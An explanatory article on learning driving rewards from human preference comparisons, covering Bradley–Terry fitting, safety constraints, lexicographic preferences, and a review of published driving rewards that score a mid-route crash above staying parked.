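# Learning rewards from human feedback when one unsafe event outweighs everything else

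## Learning a reward from comparisons of clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains machines on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step of the machine's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the behaviour by trial and error to make the total score as high as possible. Driving, unlike an arcade game, does not come with such a number. A good drive is smooth, prompt, lawful and safe, and hardly anyone could say how many points a gentle bend is worth against a late arrival. But most people can watch two short recordings and say which shows the better driving, and from enough of these answers a computer can work out a reward that would account for them. Accidents are difficult for this method to handle because a single one outweighs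 everything else in the recording.

A person might compare two ten-second clips of a car, each divided into 100 steps. In clip A, the car drives smoothly but hits a pedestrian near the end. In clip B, it brakes hard and hits nobody. Almost anyone would prefer B.

A clip is a short recording of behaviour in which each step pairs a sensor reading with the action that followed. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions, which here is the driving software. The return is the sum of the rewards over a clip or a whole drive. The viewer's answer is stored in a database as a preference label, which is 1 if the viewer prefers the first clip, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they prefer neither. For the pair A and B, in that order, the label is 0.

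Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this set-up to systems in which neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. They asked for comparisons because people gave these far more consistently than absolute scores. They showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. If a contractor judged a pair impossible to compare, the researchers dropped it. Ten-second clips are long by that standard, though the researchers found that the system learned more per clip and less per frame from longer clips.

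Driving is well suited to such questions. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), twenty-one participants compared pairs of videos from seven traffic scenarios, all shown as simplified overhead views. The study used their answers to check a scripted ranking, not for training, but the participants had the same task as the viewer of A and B.

### Fitting the reward model

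A reward model is a learned function that gives each step of behaviour a score. To learn it from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how scores turn into answers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. On this assumption the chance that a viewer prefers one clip is a logistic function of the difference between the two returns. With $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the returns of the two clips,

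$$P(\text{B preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_B-R_A)}}.$$

Two clips with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip whose return is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose return is five points higher has a 99.3% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

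Now suppose that comfort earns a reward between 0 and 0.1 per step. Clip A earns the maximum at every step, for a total of 10, minus a penalty $c$ for the collision. Clip B earns 5 because braking halves its comfort reward. If $c = 0$, A's return is 5 higher than B's, and the formula gives a 0.7% chance that a viewer prefers B. If $c = 10$, A's return falls to 0, B's is 5 higher, and the chance rises to 99.3%.

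Fitting the model means looking for scores whose predictions agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for a pair with label $\mu$ is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu \log P(\text{A preferred}) - (1-\mu)\log P(\text{B preferred}).$$

Here $\mu = 0$, so only the second term counts. It is about 5.0 when $c = 0$ and 0.007 when $c = 10$. The learning algorithm adds up the loss over all the pairs in the database and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total. A real network has no separate parameter for $c$. It has to learn, from a single label covering 200 steps of video, to give a very low score to steps that look like a collision. The label for A and B pushes the penalty up from zero but doesn't determine how large it should be.

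The formula uses only the difference between returns, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding one point to every step of both clips changes the returns to $110 - c$ and 105 but leaves the prediction the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, which doesn't harm training. But because the zero point is arbitrary, nobody can tell from one clip's return alone that the clip was dangerous.

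People also make mistakes when comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a viewer answers at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is clearly better. With that correction, the two predictions in the example become 5.6% and 94.4%. I think this small change matters for accidents because it limits the effect of a single mistake. If the penalty were 100 and one viewer clicked on A by mistake, the uncorrected loss for that pair would be 95, which would push strongly towards a smaller penalty. With the correction, the loss from a single pair cannot exceed about 3.

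Bradley–Terry is a convenient choice, but there are alternatives. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes both videos as input and predicts which is preferred, whereas Bradley–Terry scores each video separately and combines the scores only in the loss. On tasks outside the training data, this raised a measure of how well the system ranked trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. Predicting a preference between two videos doesn't give a score for a single step, so Robometer has separate outputs for progress and success that do. The older Bradley–Terry model is still widely used. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it for a simulated robot arm, with labels from a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text as input) instead of a person, and tests it against a variant that learns from rankings of whole groups of clips.

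### Acting on the fitted model

The fitted reward model can replace the programmer's reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. The policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward model learned from their comparisons while the policy trained on the model's latest scores. With 700 human comparisons per task, they came close to the performance of policies trained on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. In the racing game Enduro, the policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars for much of the time, although the game gives no points for this.

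The reward model needed fresh comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally over and over. A reward model for driving that had learned about comfort but not collisions could lead to the same kind of failure, since the policy with the highest predicted return would be one that keeps the ride smooth even when that means hitting a pedestrian.

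Planning is the other way to use the scores, and it needs no further training of a policy. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car-racing game. Its controller generates a set of plausible action sequences and runs each through a simulator trained on recorded behaviour to predict what would happen next. It adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, carries out the first few actions of the best one, and plans again from the car's new state. Given a choice between A and B, such a planner takes B whenever $c$ exceeds 5.

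### A separate cost

In everything so far the collision has shared one number with comfort. One can instead keep danger in an account of its own. Each step then receives a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost, the average over many drives, stays below a threshold $d$. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write it, in essence, as

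$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R$ its expected return and $J_C$ its expected total cost. If a collision costs 1, nothing else costs anything and each drive ends at the first collision, then $J_C$ is simply the share of drives that end in one (leaving aside the discount that these formulas usually apply to later steps). A threshold of 0.001 allows one such drive in a thousand.

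According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), linear programming can solve such a problem exactly when the problem is small and its dynamics are known. Traffic is neither, so a common approach is to turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty. The policy maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

and the multiplier $\lambda$, which may not fall below zero, changes after each round of training by the rule

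$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ as a step size. Suppose the current policy hits somebody on three drives in a thousand, against a threshold of one. The excess is 0.002, and with a step size of 100 the multiplier rises by 0.2 in every round for as long as the excess lasts. Once the policy does better than the threshold, the multiplier falls again. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) applies the same rule where several agents share one cost.

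At any given moment $\lambda$ plays the same role as $c$ did, since a collision takes $\lambda$ points off the score. But people now choose how often a collision may happen, rather than how much comfort it is worth giving up to avoid one. That seems to me an easier question to answer in public, though still an unpleasant one. A limit on the average is still weaker than a prohibition, because if the limit is one collision in a thousand drives, a policy that collides that often satisfies the constraint.

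The rule also does not guarantee that the trained policy stays within the limit. The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, and it keeps rising until the policy is back within it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed violations during training to this lag, which makes the system overshoot and oscillate. They proposed a rule that also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast the cost is changing.

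Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested both rules on eight simulated tasks. In one, where a robot heads for a goal, the standard rule under a cost limit of 25 ended with an average return of 22.8 and a cost of 25.5. Under a limit of 10, it kept the cost to 9.1, but the return fell to 6.6. The newer rule (with its rate-of-change term set to zero) kept the return at 22.3 under the same limit of 10, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the limit. Neither rule was consistently better across tasks and limits. I find the drop in return more instructive, because it means that the return lost for a little extra safety can vary greatly within one task, and whoever picks the limit may not know how large that loss will be.

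These experiments had a cost function to start from. When nobody can write one down, a cost model can take its place. This is a learned function, separate from the reward model, that scores only danger. Li and colleagues fit theirs using the Bradley–Terry formula with the signs reversed, so that the clip with the lower total cost is more likely to be preferred. They also label each clip safe or unsafe, which sets the zero of the cost scale at the boundary between the two, a reference point that comparisons alone don't provide. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had already built a cost model of this kind for language models' answers. They first required every answer to be harmless, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and constrained the average cost instead.

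### Three questions for any such method

Methods differ in who identifies an event as unsafe. In the simplest version, nobody does. The viewer records only a preference for clip B, so the label is the same whether B was safer or just a little smoother. Li and colleagues collect an explicit safety verdict on each clip. A programmer with access to a simulator could instead write a test that detects collisions without viewers.

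Methods also differ in how the event's weight enters the learned objective. The weight may be part of the reward, as $c$ is, or part of a multiplier that a threshold controls. It may also enter through the preference label. Kazantzidis and colleagues record a weaker preference as a soft label, a number strictly between 0 and 1 such as 0.75, and can keep the full 0 or 1 for pairs in which one clip is unsafe.

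Finally, people can't reject a clip of a rare event unless such a clip exists. Christiano and colleagues took clips from the policy's own attempts, which is acceptable in an arcade game but not on a street. The databases are also small. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used a few thousand pairs. If one clip in a thousand showed a collision, 3,000 pairs drawn at random would contain about six collision clips.

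## Why one unsafe event decides a comparison, and what the comparison leaves open

Suppose the database contains a few clips of collisions. Viewers will reject nearly all of them, and a handful of these labels is enough for a reward model to learn that collisions are bad. The size of the penalty is harder to learn, because 15 points fits the labels about as well as 5 million, although cars trained with the two penalties would drive very differently. This ambiguity comes partly from the Bradley–Terry formula and partly from the labels, which record a viewer's choice but not which of several possible reasons led to it.

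### Why viewers choose clip B

In expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, a person assigns a number to every outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian is then a very large but finite loss, and it decides the comparison because ten seconds of comfort cannot make up for it. On this account, the same viewer would accept some small risk of a collision in exchange for something worthwhile, as most people who drive to work do.

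But viewers may not weigh safety against comfort at all. Under a lexicographic order, they compare safety first and consider comfort only if the clips are equally safe. Amos Tversky proposed a looser rule in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). The chooser picks an aspect at random, with important aspects more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. A viewer who starts with "nobody gets hurt" discards clip A without considering comfort, while one who starts with "a smooth ride" discards clip B. Under Tversky's rule, an occasional label in favour of the collision therefore need not be a mistake.

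Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman reviewed a different kind of evidence in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001). They argued that when good and bad elements combine, people tend to judge the whole as worse than the sum of its parts. In their example, brief contact with a cockroach spoils a good meal, while no amount of good food makes a heap of cockroaches appetising. Applying this to ten-second driving clips is an extrapolation, but if it holds, it conflicts with a reward model that adds up the steps. A viewer who gives clip A no credit for its smoothness judges its return to be $-c$, while the model computes $10 - c$. To reproduce that viewer's answers, the model needs a penalty 10 points larger than the viewer's own. For a collision clip that was uncomfortable throughout, the viewer's own penalty fits as it is, so no single value of $c$ is right for both clips.

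### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

All of these accounts start from what happened in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part,

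$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $R$ is the return of the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the largest total reward that anyone could still earn from situation $s$. The chance of preferring a clip is again a logistic function of a difference, with the lower regret favoured.

Unlike summed rewards, regret accounts for the state in which a clip ends. If both clips stop one step before the impact, clip A has a return of 9.9 and no collision, and clip B has a return of 4.95. On summed rewards, B has a 0.7% chance of being preferred, although anyone watching can see that the car in clip A is about to hit the pedestrian. If braking is the best available drive, nothing after the tenth second counts, and $c = 11$, then the best total from the start is 5. In clip A the last step brings 0.1 for comfort and then the collision, so the regret is $5 - (9.9 + 0.1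 - 11) = 6$. Clip B has a regret of 0, so on regret the chance that the viewer prefers it is 99.8%. Knox and colleagues give a similar example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit and another escapes a crash with only a scrape.

The researchers tested the idea on people with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for arriving and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. After a training session, participants compared pairs of short routes. The final data set held 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing at random gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on these answers, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model was clearly better, though both models left much of the variation unexplained. The researchers dropped everyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting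 one, taking this as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This was sensible for their purpose, but it makes the data less useful for studying accidents, because it removed the answers that would have shown how often people misjudge an unsafe event.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that the viewer may not know what the best behaviour would have been. Their method, *SP3O*, which trains a policy from comparisons without a reward model, instead assumes that viewers add to the clip's rewards a rough estimate of how the policy shown would continue. The objection applies well to a chess position or an awkward merge, but less to clip A, where a viewer needs no expertise to see that the car should have braked.

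When chance affects what happens next, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from each action's average result and ignore the luck that followed. A car that speeds past a child at the kerb gets the same regret whether or not the child steps out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the average or the actual result, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), whose title abbreviates reinforcement learning from human feedback, examines that possibility. It also notes that the summed-reward model remains attractive despite its poorer fit, because learning a reward with it is simpler.

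Many systems therefore fit sums of rewards to answers that people may have given for other reasons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people are judging decisions. The learned score for a step then measures how much worse the action was than the best one available. The score for speeding past the child would depend on the risk at that moment, and a researcher would be wrong to read it as the penalty for a collision.

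### The continuity axiom

A finite loss and a lexicographic order lead to the same label for A and B. They differ only when outcomes are uncertain, because a finite loss satisfies the continuity axiom and a lexicographic order does not. Continuity is one of four conditions in the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) apply it to a car that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked and a car that arrives safely. If a person ranks these in that order, from worst to best, continuity requires some probability of crashing at which the person is indifferent between staying parked and setting off. Drivers appear to make a rough judgement of this kind when they refuse to go out in severe weather.

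The other three conditions are that a person can compare any two options, that their preferences do not run in circles, and that mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order. Someone who meets all four conditions ranks gambles by the average of a single number assigned to each outcome, so a single reward seems like a reasonable summary of what people want.

A true lexicographic order does not satisfy continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows this by assuming an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option. For example, a smooth safe drive is better than a rough safe drive, but a gamble between the smooth drive and a collision is worse than the rough drive whenever the collision has a probability above zero. No probability makes the gamble and the rough drive equally good, as continuity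 would require.

Such preferences are still coherent. Hausner proved in 1954 that people who meet the other three conditions also rank gambles by averages, but may need several of them, compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues show that when one outcome is infinitely bad, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the expected utility if it is avoided. They also find that a finite lexicographic problem with discounting always has a deterministic best policy, an advantage over the constrained problem of the previous section, where the best policy may have to choose its actions partly at random.

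Taken literally, though, a lexicographic order would keep every car parked, because even the safest drive carries more risk than staying parked. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only aims that people cannot trade off, and that such aims may be less common in practice. A preference for clip B is not evidence that safety is one of these aims. Both clips show what has already happened, and a viewer who assigns the unsafe event a finite loss gives the same answer as one who assigns it an infinite loss.

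### What one reward cannot express

If some people do hold lexicographic preferences about safety, no choice of $c$ can represent those preferences. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They prove that it can rank policies in the same order as an objective built from several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out lexicographic orders except in degenerate cases, such as when two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

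The pedestrian example shows why. One policy drives roughly, earns nothing for comfort and never collides. Another drives smoothly and earns 5 points in almost every encounter, but hits the pedestrian in one out of two million. The lexicographic order ranks the rough policy first. With the collision penalty $c$ at 5 million, the smooth policy loses an average of 2.5 points per encounter to collisions and still scores higher. A larger penalty corrects the ranking of these two policies, but a smooth policy that collides rarely enough would still outscore the rough one.

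A weighted sum of reward and safety cannot express a safety constraint either. A constraint ranks policies by reward alone if they meet the safety threshold and by safety alone if they miss it, whereas a weighted sum gives each unit of safety the same weight on both sides of the threshold.

A reward function also cannot make a car cautious by rescaling returns. A person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this preference with a curve on which each further point adds less value. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the discount on later steps is extreme, no second reward function can apply such a curve to the returns of every conceivable drive.

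These results are about ranking all policies. If only one particular policy has to come out best, a single reward is enough, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. The limits still matter less for a car in a known and fixed setting, where one large penalty may work well enough and the harder problem is finding how large it should be.

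### A penalty that ranks every clip correctly

If clips have a limited length, a finite collision penalty is enough to match the choices of viewers who always prefer a clip without a collision to a clip with one. Comfort adds between 0 and 10 points to a clip of 100 steps. With a collision penalty of $c$, a clip with a collision has a return of at most $10 - c$, and a clip without one has a return of at least 0. If $c$ is above 10, every collision-free clip therefore has a higher return than every clip with a collision.

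The figure of 10 depends on the length of the drive. At ten steps per second, an hour's drive can earn 3,600 points for comfort. With $c = 11$, a perfectly smooth hour that includes a collision scores 3,589, while an hour at half comfort without a collision scores 1,800. The penalty has to exceed 3,600 to rank hour-long drives correctly.

For ten-second clips, $c = 11$ gets every comparison right. It is still far too small to drive with, because a policy has to act before anyone knows which clip will result. Suppose a smooth policy earns 10 points for comfort and hits the pedestrian with probability $p$, while a careful policy always brakes and earns 5. The smooth policy has the higher expected return when

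$$10 - cp > 5, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{5}{c}.$$

With $c = 11$ the limit is $5/11$, about 45%. A reward model that predicts every viewer's choice would thus favour a policy that hits the pedestrian in four encounters out of ten. If people would accept this gain in comfort only at a risk below one in a million, $c$ must be about 5 million.

| Penalty $c$ | Predicted chance that a viewer prefers B to A | Pull of one more label on $c$ | Risk below which the smooth policy scores higher |
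|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 50% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 45% |
| 15 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about $5.5 \times 10^{-42}$ | 5% |
| 5,000,000 | almost 100% | zero in practice | one in a million |

### Why the labels do not supply the number

The third column of the table follows from the loss. The two returns differ by $c - 5$, so a label in favour of clip B has a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-(c-5)})$. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with $c$, tells the learning algorithm how far to move. With $P$ for the predicted chance that the viewer prefers B,

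$$-\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dc} = 1 - P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c-5}}.$$

The better the model already predicts an answer, the less it learns from that answer. The upward pull is 0.5 at $c = 5$ and 0.0067 at $c = 10$. At $c = 15$ it is almost zero, though the smooth policy may still hit the pedestrian in a third of all encounters.

Longer training helps very little. An algorithm that adjusts $c$ directly with a step size of 1 needs about 22,000 updates to raise it from 0 to 15 and about 3.3 million to reach 20. Each further point takes roughly 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. With a thousand copies of the label, $c$ would be only about 7 points higher after the same number of updates.

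The labels hardly distinguish one large penalty from another, so a faster algorithm would not solve the problem either. It would take some 24,000 correct answers to this one question before the evidence favoured a penalty of 5 million over one of 15 by even three to one. The comparisons provide only a lower bound, because small penalties predict the answers badly while all values above about 15 predict them almost equally well. The penalty a real network learns then depends on when the researchers stop training and how strongly they discourage large scores.

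Other pairs of clips could help only if viewers found them hard to decide. When both clips contain a collision, the penalty cancels out. When only one does, the other would have to be almost as bad for some other reason, and nothing in the example comes close to a penalty of 5 million. Lost comfort would take 58 days of driving to add up to that much. A viewer would then have to judge whether 58 days of perfect smoothness make up for running somebody over, and many would refuse to answer.

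In theory, comparisons can reveal more than order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data. If viewers never make mistakes, their answers give only the order of the clips, which is not enough when chance affects outcomes. If viewers err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the error rate also reveals the size of the difference, because people confuse two clips more often when the clips are closer in value. In the example one could observe $P$ and calculate

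$$c = 5 + \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

But for a penalty of 5 million, the formula predicts one error in $e^{4{,}999{,}995}$ answers, a rate too low for anyone to observe. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors.

The regret paper contains a smaller proof of the same kind. A safe action gives 0 points, and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10 points, with equal probability. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, a viewer who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the learner cannot work out which action is better from any number of these comparisons.

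Knox and colleagues also show that the arbitrary zero point of the scale can matter when a collision ends the drive, though it makes no difference when all drives last equally long. If $c = 11$ and we subtract 0.2 from the reward of every step, each step earns between $-0.2$ and $-0.1$, and the predictions for clips of equal length don't change. But a collision with 1,000 steps still to go loses 11 points and avoids a loss of at least 100, so the policy with the highest return crashes early. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in grid games that could end early, unless they added a stopgap correction.

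### The effect of mistaken labels

So far every viewer has answered correctly. With some wrong answers there is a best-fitting penalty after all, but its size depends on how careful the viewers were. The best fit makes the predicted chance equal to the observed share of answers. If 1% of the labels on the pair A and B are wrong, then $P = 0.99$ and

$$c = 5 + \log 99 \approx 9.6.$$

This best fit is below 10, so the model no longer ranks all clips correctly. The smoothest possible clip with a collision has a return of 0.4 and ranks above a collision-free clip that earns nothing for comfort. If only one label in a thousand is wrong, the best fit rises to 11.9, although the danger to pedestrians is the same in both cases. Contractors who answer in three to five seconds may well make more than one mistake in a hundred, even without counting honest disagreement between them.

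Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which keeps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip below 95%. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the observed 99% is above that limit, and the fit keeps improving however large $c$ gets. If 6% are wrong, the best fit is $c = 9.5$. So depending on a guess about carelessness, the same method either sets no upper limit on the penalty or makes it too low to rank the clips.

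### Asking people to compare risks

We can ask people how much risk they would accept, which is the missing information. A viewer could choose between a policy that always brakes and a smooth policy that hits the pedestrian with a stated probability. Someone who prefers braking when the risk is one in a thousand assigns the collision a penalty above 5,000. If the same person accepts the smooth policy at one in ten million, the penalty is below 50 million. Seven more answers, if consistent, would bring the two limits to within 8% of each other, with each answer halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. This works in principle because, as Skalse and colleagues prove, preferences between lotteries over whole drives determine the reward up to its scale and other changes that do not affect the ranking of policies.

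A viewer who judges by regret provides some of this information with ordinary clips. If the risk of smooth driving is one in a thousand and the viewer rejects a clip in which the smooth car caused no accident, the penalty must again exceed 5,000. This assumes the viewer can judge the risk from the video. A risk of one in ten may be visible in the gap between car and pedestrian, but a risk of one in a million looks the same as no risk.

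Another option is to ask people for amounts instead of choices. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can reliably find the language model people most prefer from choices between answers alone. The choices do not show, for example, whether correcting a factual error on one question is worth more than better style on another. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better answer, and found that training with these amounts gave better results on standard tests than training on choices alone. For a collision, the question would be how much comfort or money a person would give up to lower a small risk. The answer, like a choice between risks, would depend on how well that person understands small probabilities.

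There is good evidence that people have a poor grasp of small probabilities. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between 5 pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000, which has the same average payoff. Of those asked, 72% took the gamble. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases the small chance seems to have counted for more than its numerical value. By contrast, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes themselves chose as if rare events were less likely than they were.

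Both errors would distort the penalty. If viewers treat a stated risk of one in a million as ten in a million, they will reject risks they would accept if they understood the number, and the penalty inferred from their answers will be ten times too large. If they treat it as one in ten million, the penalty will be ten times too small. Letting viewers experience the risk is hardly practical, since a million ten-second clips would run for 116 days.

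Better questions may reduce the error. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (*Making Low Probabilities Useful*, 2001) asked people to judge the safety of chemical plants and concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with familiar risks, to tell low probabilities apart. For driving, kilometres per crash provides this kind of context, and accident statistics already exist for it.

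## Published driving rewards that accept too many crashes

Questions about acceptable risk can also test an existing reward function. One picks a few drives that people would rank the same way, adds up the rewards for each, and checks whether the totals match that ranking. Knox and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, their 2021 review of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these closely, all with hand-written rewards. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and task, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details. The ten systems date from 2017 to 2020 and are no longer current, but the same test works for any reward function.

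### A crash halfway against a parked car

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presumed, reasonably but without running a survey, that any suitable group of people would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (the tenth came from a task in which collisions seemed to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

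| Driving task | Penalty for the collision itself | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds of pedestrians | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junctions with blocked views | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, 2018 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, 2020, with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
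| Town, 2020, from camera images | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Some of these collision penalties are small compared with the other rewards and penalties in the same task. The 2018 town task deducts 100 points for a collision with a vehicle, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the loss in a fifth of a second. In the 2020 task with a motion planner, the parked car loses thousands of points for failing to match its target speed, so crashing would have scored higher than staying parked even with a collision penalty of 3,000. Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge the racing game by the standards of real roads.

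The two rewards that pass the test, in the first two rows, give no points for partial progress. Both subtract points for time taken, and the junction reward adds a point for arriving. All seven that fail use reward shaping. In addition to points for the outcome, they give points for behaviour that the designer expects to be useful, such as holding a certain speed or staying in the middle of the lane. Shaping makes learning easier because the car receives feedback long before it arrives. But a car that crashes halfway has already collected half of these points.

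Rewarding progress causes problems even when there is no crash. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for the proportion of the route covered gives both cars the same score on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second.

### The indifference point in kilometres per crash

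Ranking the crash below the parked car is a low bar, since it only means that the reward does not favour setting off towards a certain collision. The second test measures how likely the collision has to be before parking scores higher. It adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and uses the continuity axiom to look for the probability $p$ of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

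$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the return of each drive. This is the reward's indifference point. To compare it with accident statistics, Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ safe trips, and the crash itself happens after half a trip, so for a route of length $L$

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times L.$$

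In their worked example, the route is 1 km long, and the returns are −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving safely. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, driving and staying parked score equally when $-5 = 10p - 10(1-p)$. This gives $p = 0.25$, or one safe trip for every three crashes. Per crash, the car therefore averages a third of a kilometre on safe trips and half a kilometre on the trip that ends in the crash, for a total of 0.83 km. Any policy that drives further than that between crashes scores higher than staying parked.

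For the junction task, $p$ is 0.83 and the distance is 0.11 km. The crowd-driving system, LeTS-Drive, is the strictest of the nine, with $p = 0.9617$ on a 40-metre route, or 1.02 km per crash. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for it, which seems to leave out the effect of speed. The −2,342 in the table is the value that fits their $p$.) Its penalty for a collision at $v$ metres per second is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same formula and calls the penalty huge. In LeTS-Drive, the penalty is still small enough that driving with a crash about every kilometre beats parking.

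For comparison, the reviewers estimated how often drunk teenagers crash. They multiplied police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's, and the LeTS-Drive reward accepts a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. These figures imply roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

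These distances are rough. Police never hear of many minor collisions, whereas a simulator may count every one. The result also depends on how a parked car is scored. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses a point per second for up to 120 seconds. With a 60-second limit, the indifference point would rise to about 3.2 km. If the car could decline the trip for 0 points, even a perfect drive, which scores −31, would be worse than staying parked. But with a factor of 2,000, the distances could be far off without changing the conclusion.

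The formula becomes simpler when a parked car scores 0, each kilometre of driving earns $g$ points and a crash costs $c$. The crash halfway then returns $gL/2 - c$ and the safe arrival $gL$, and the route length cancels out:

$$\text{km per crash} = \frac{c}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = g \times \text{km per crash}.$$

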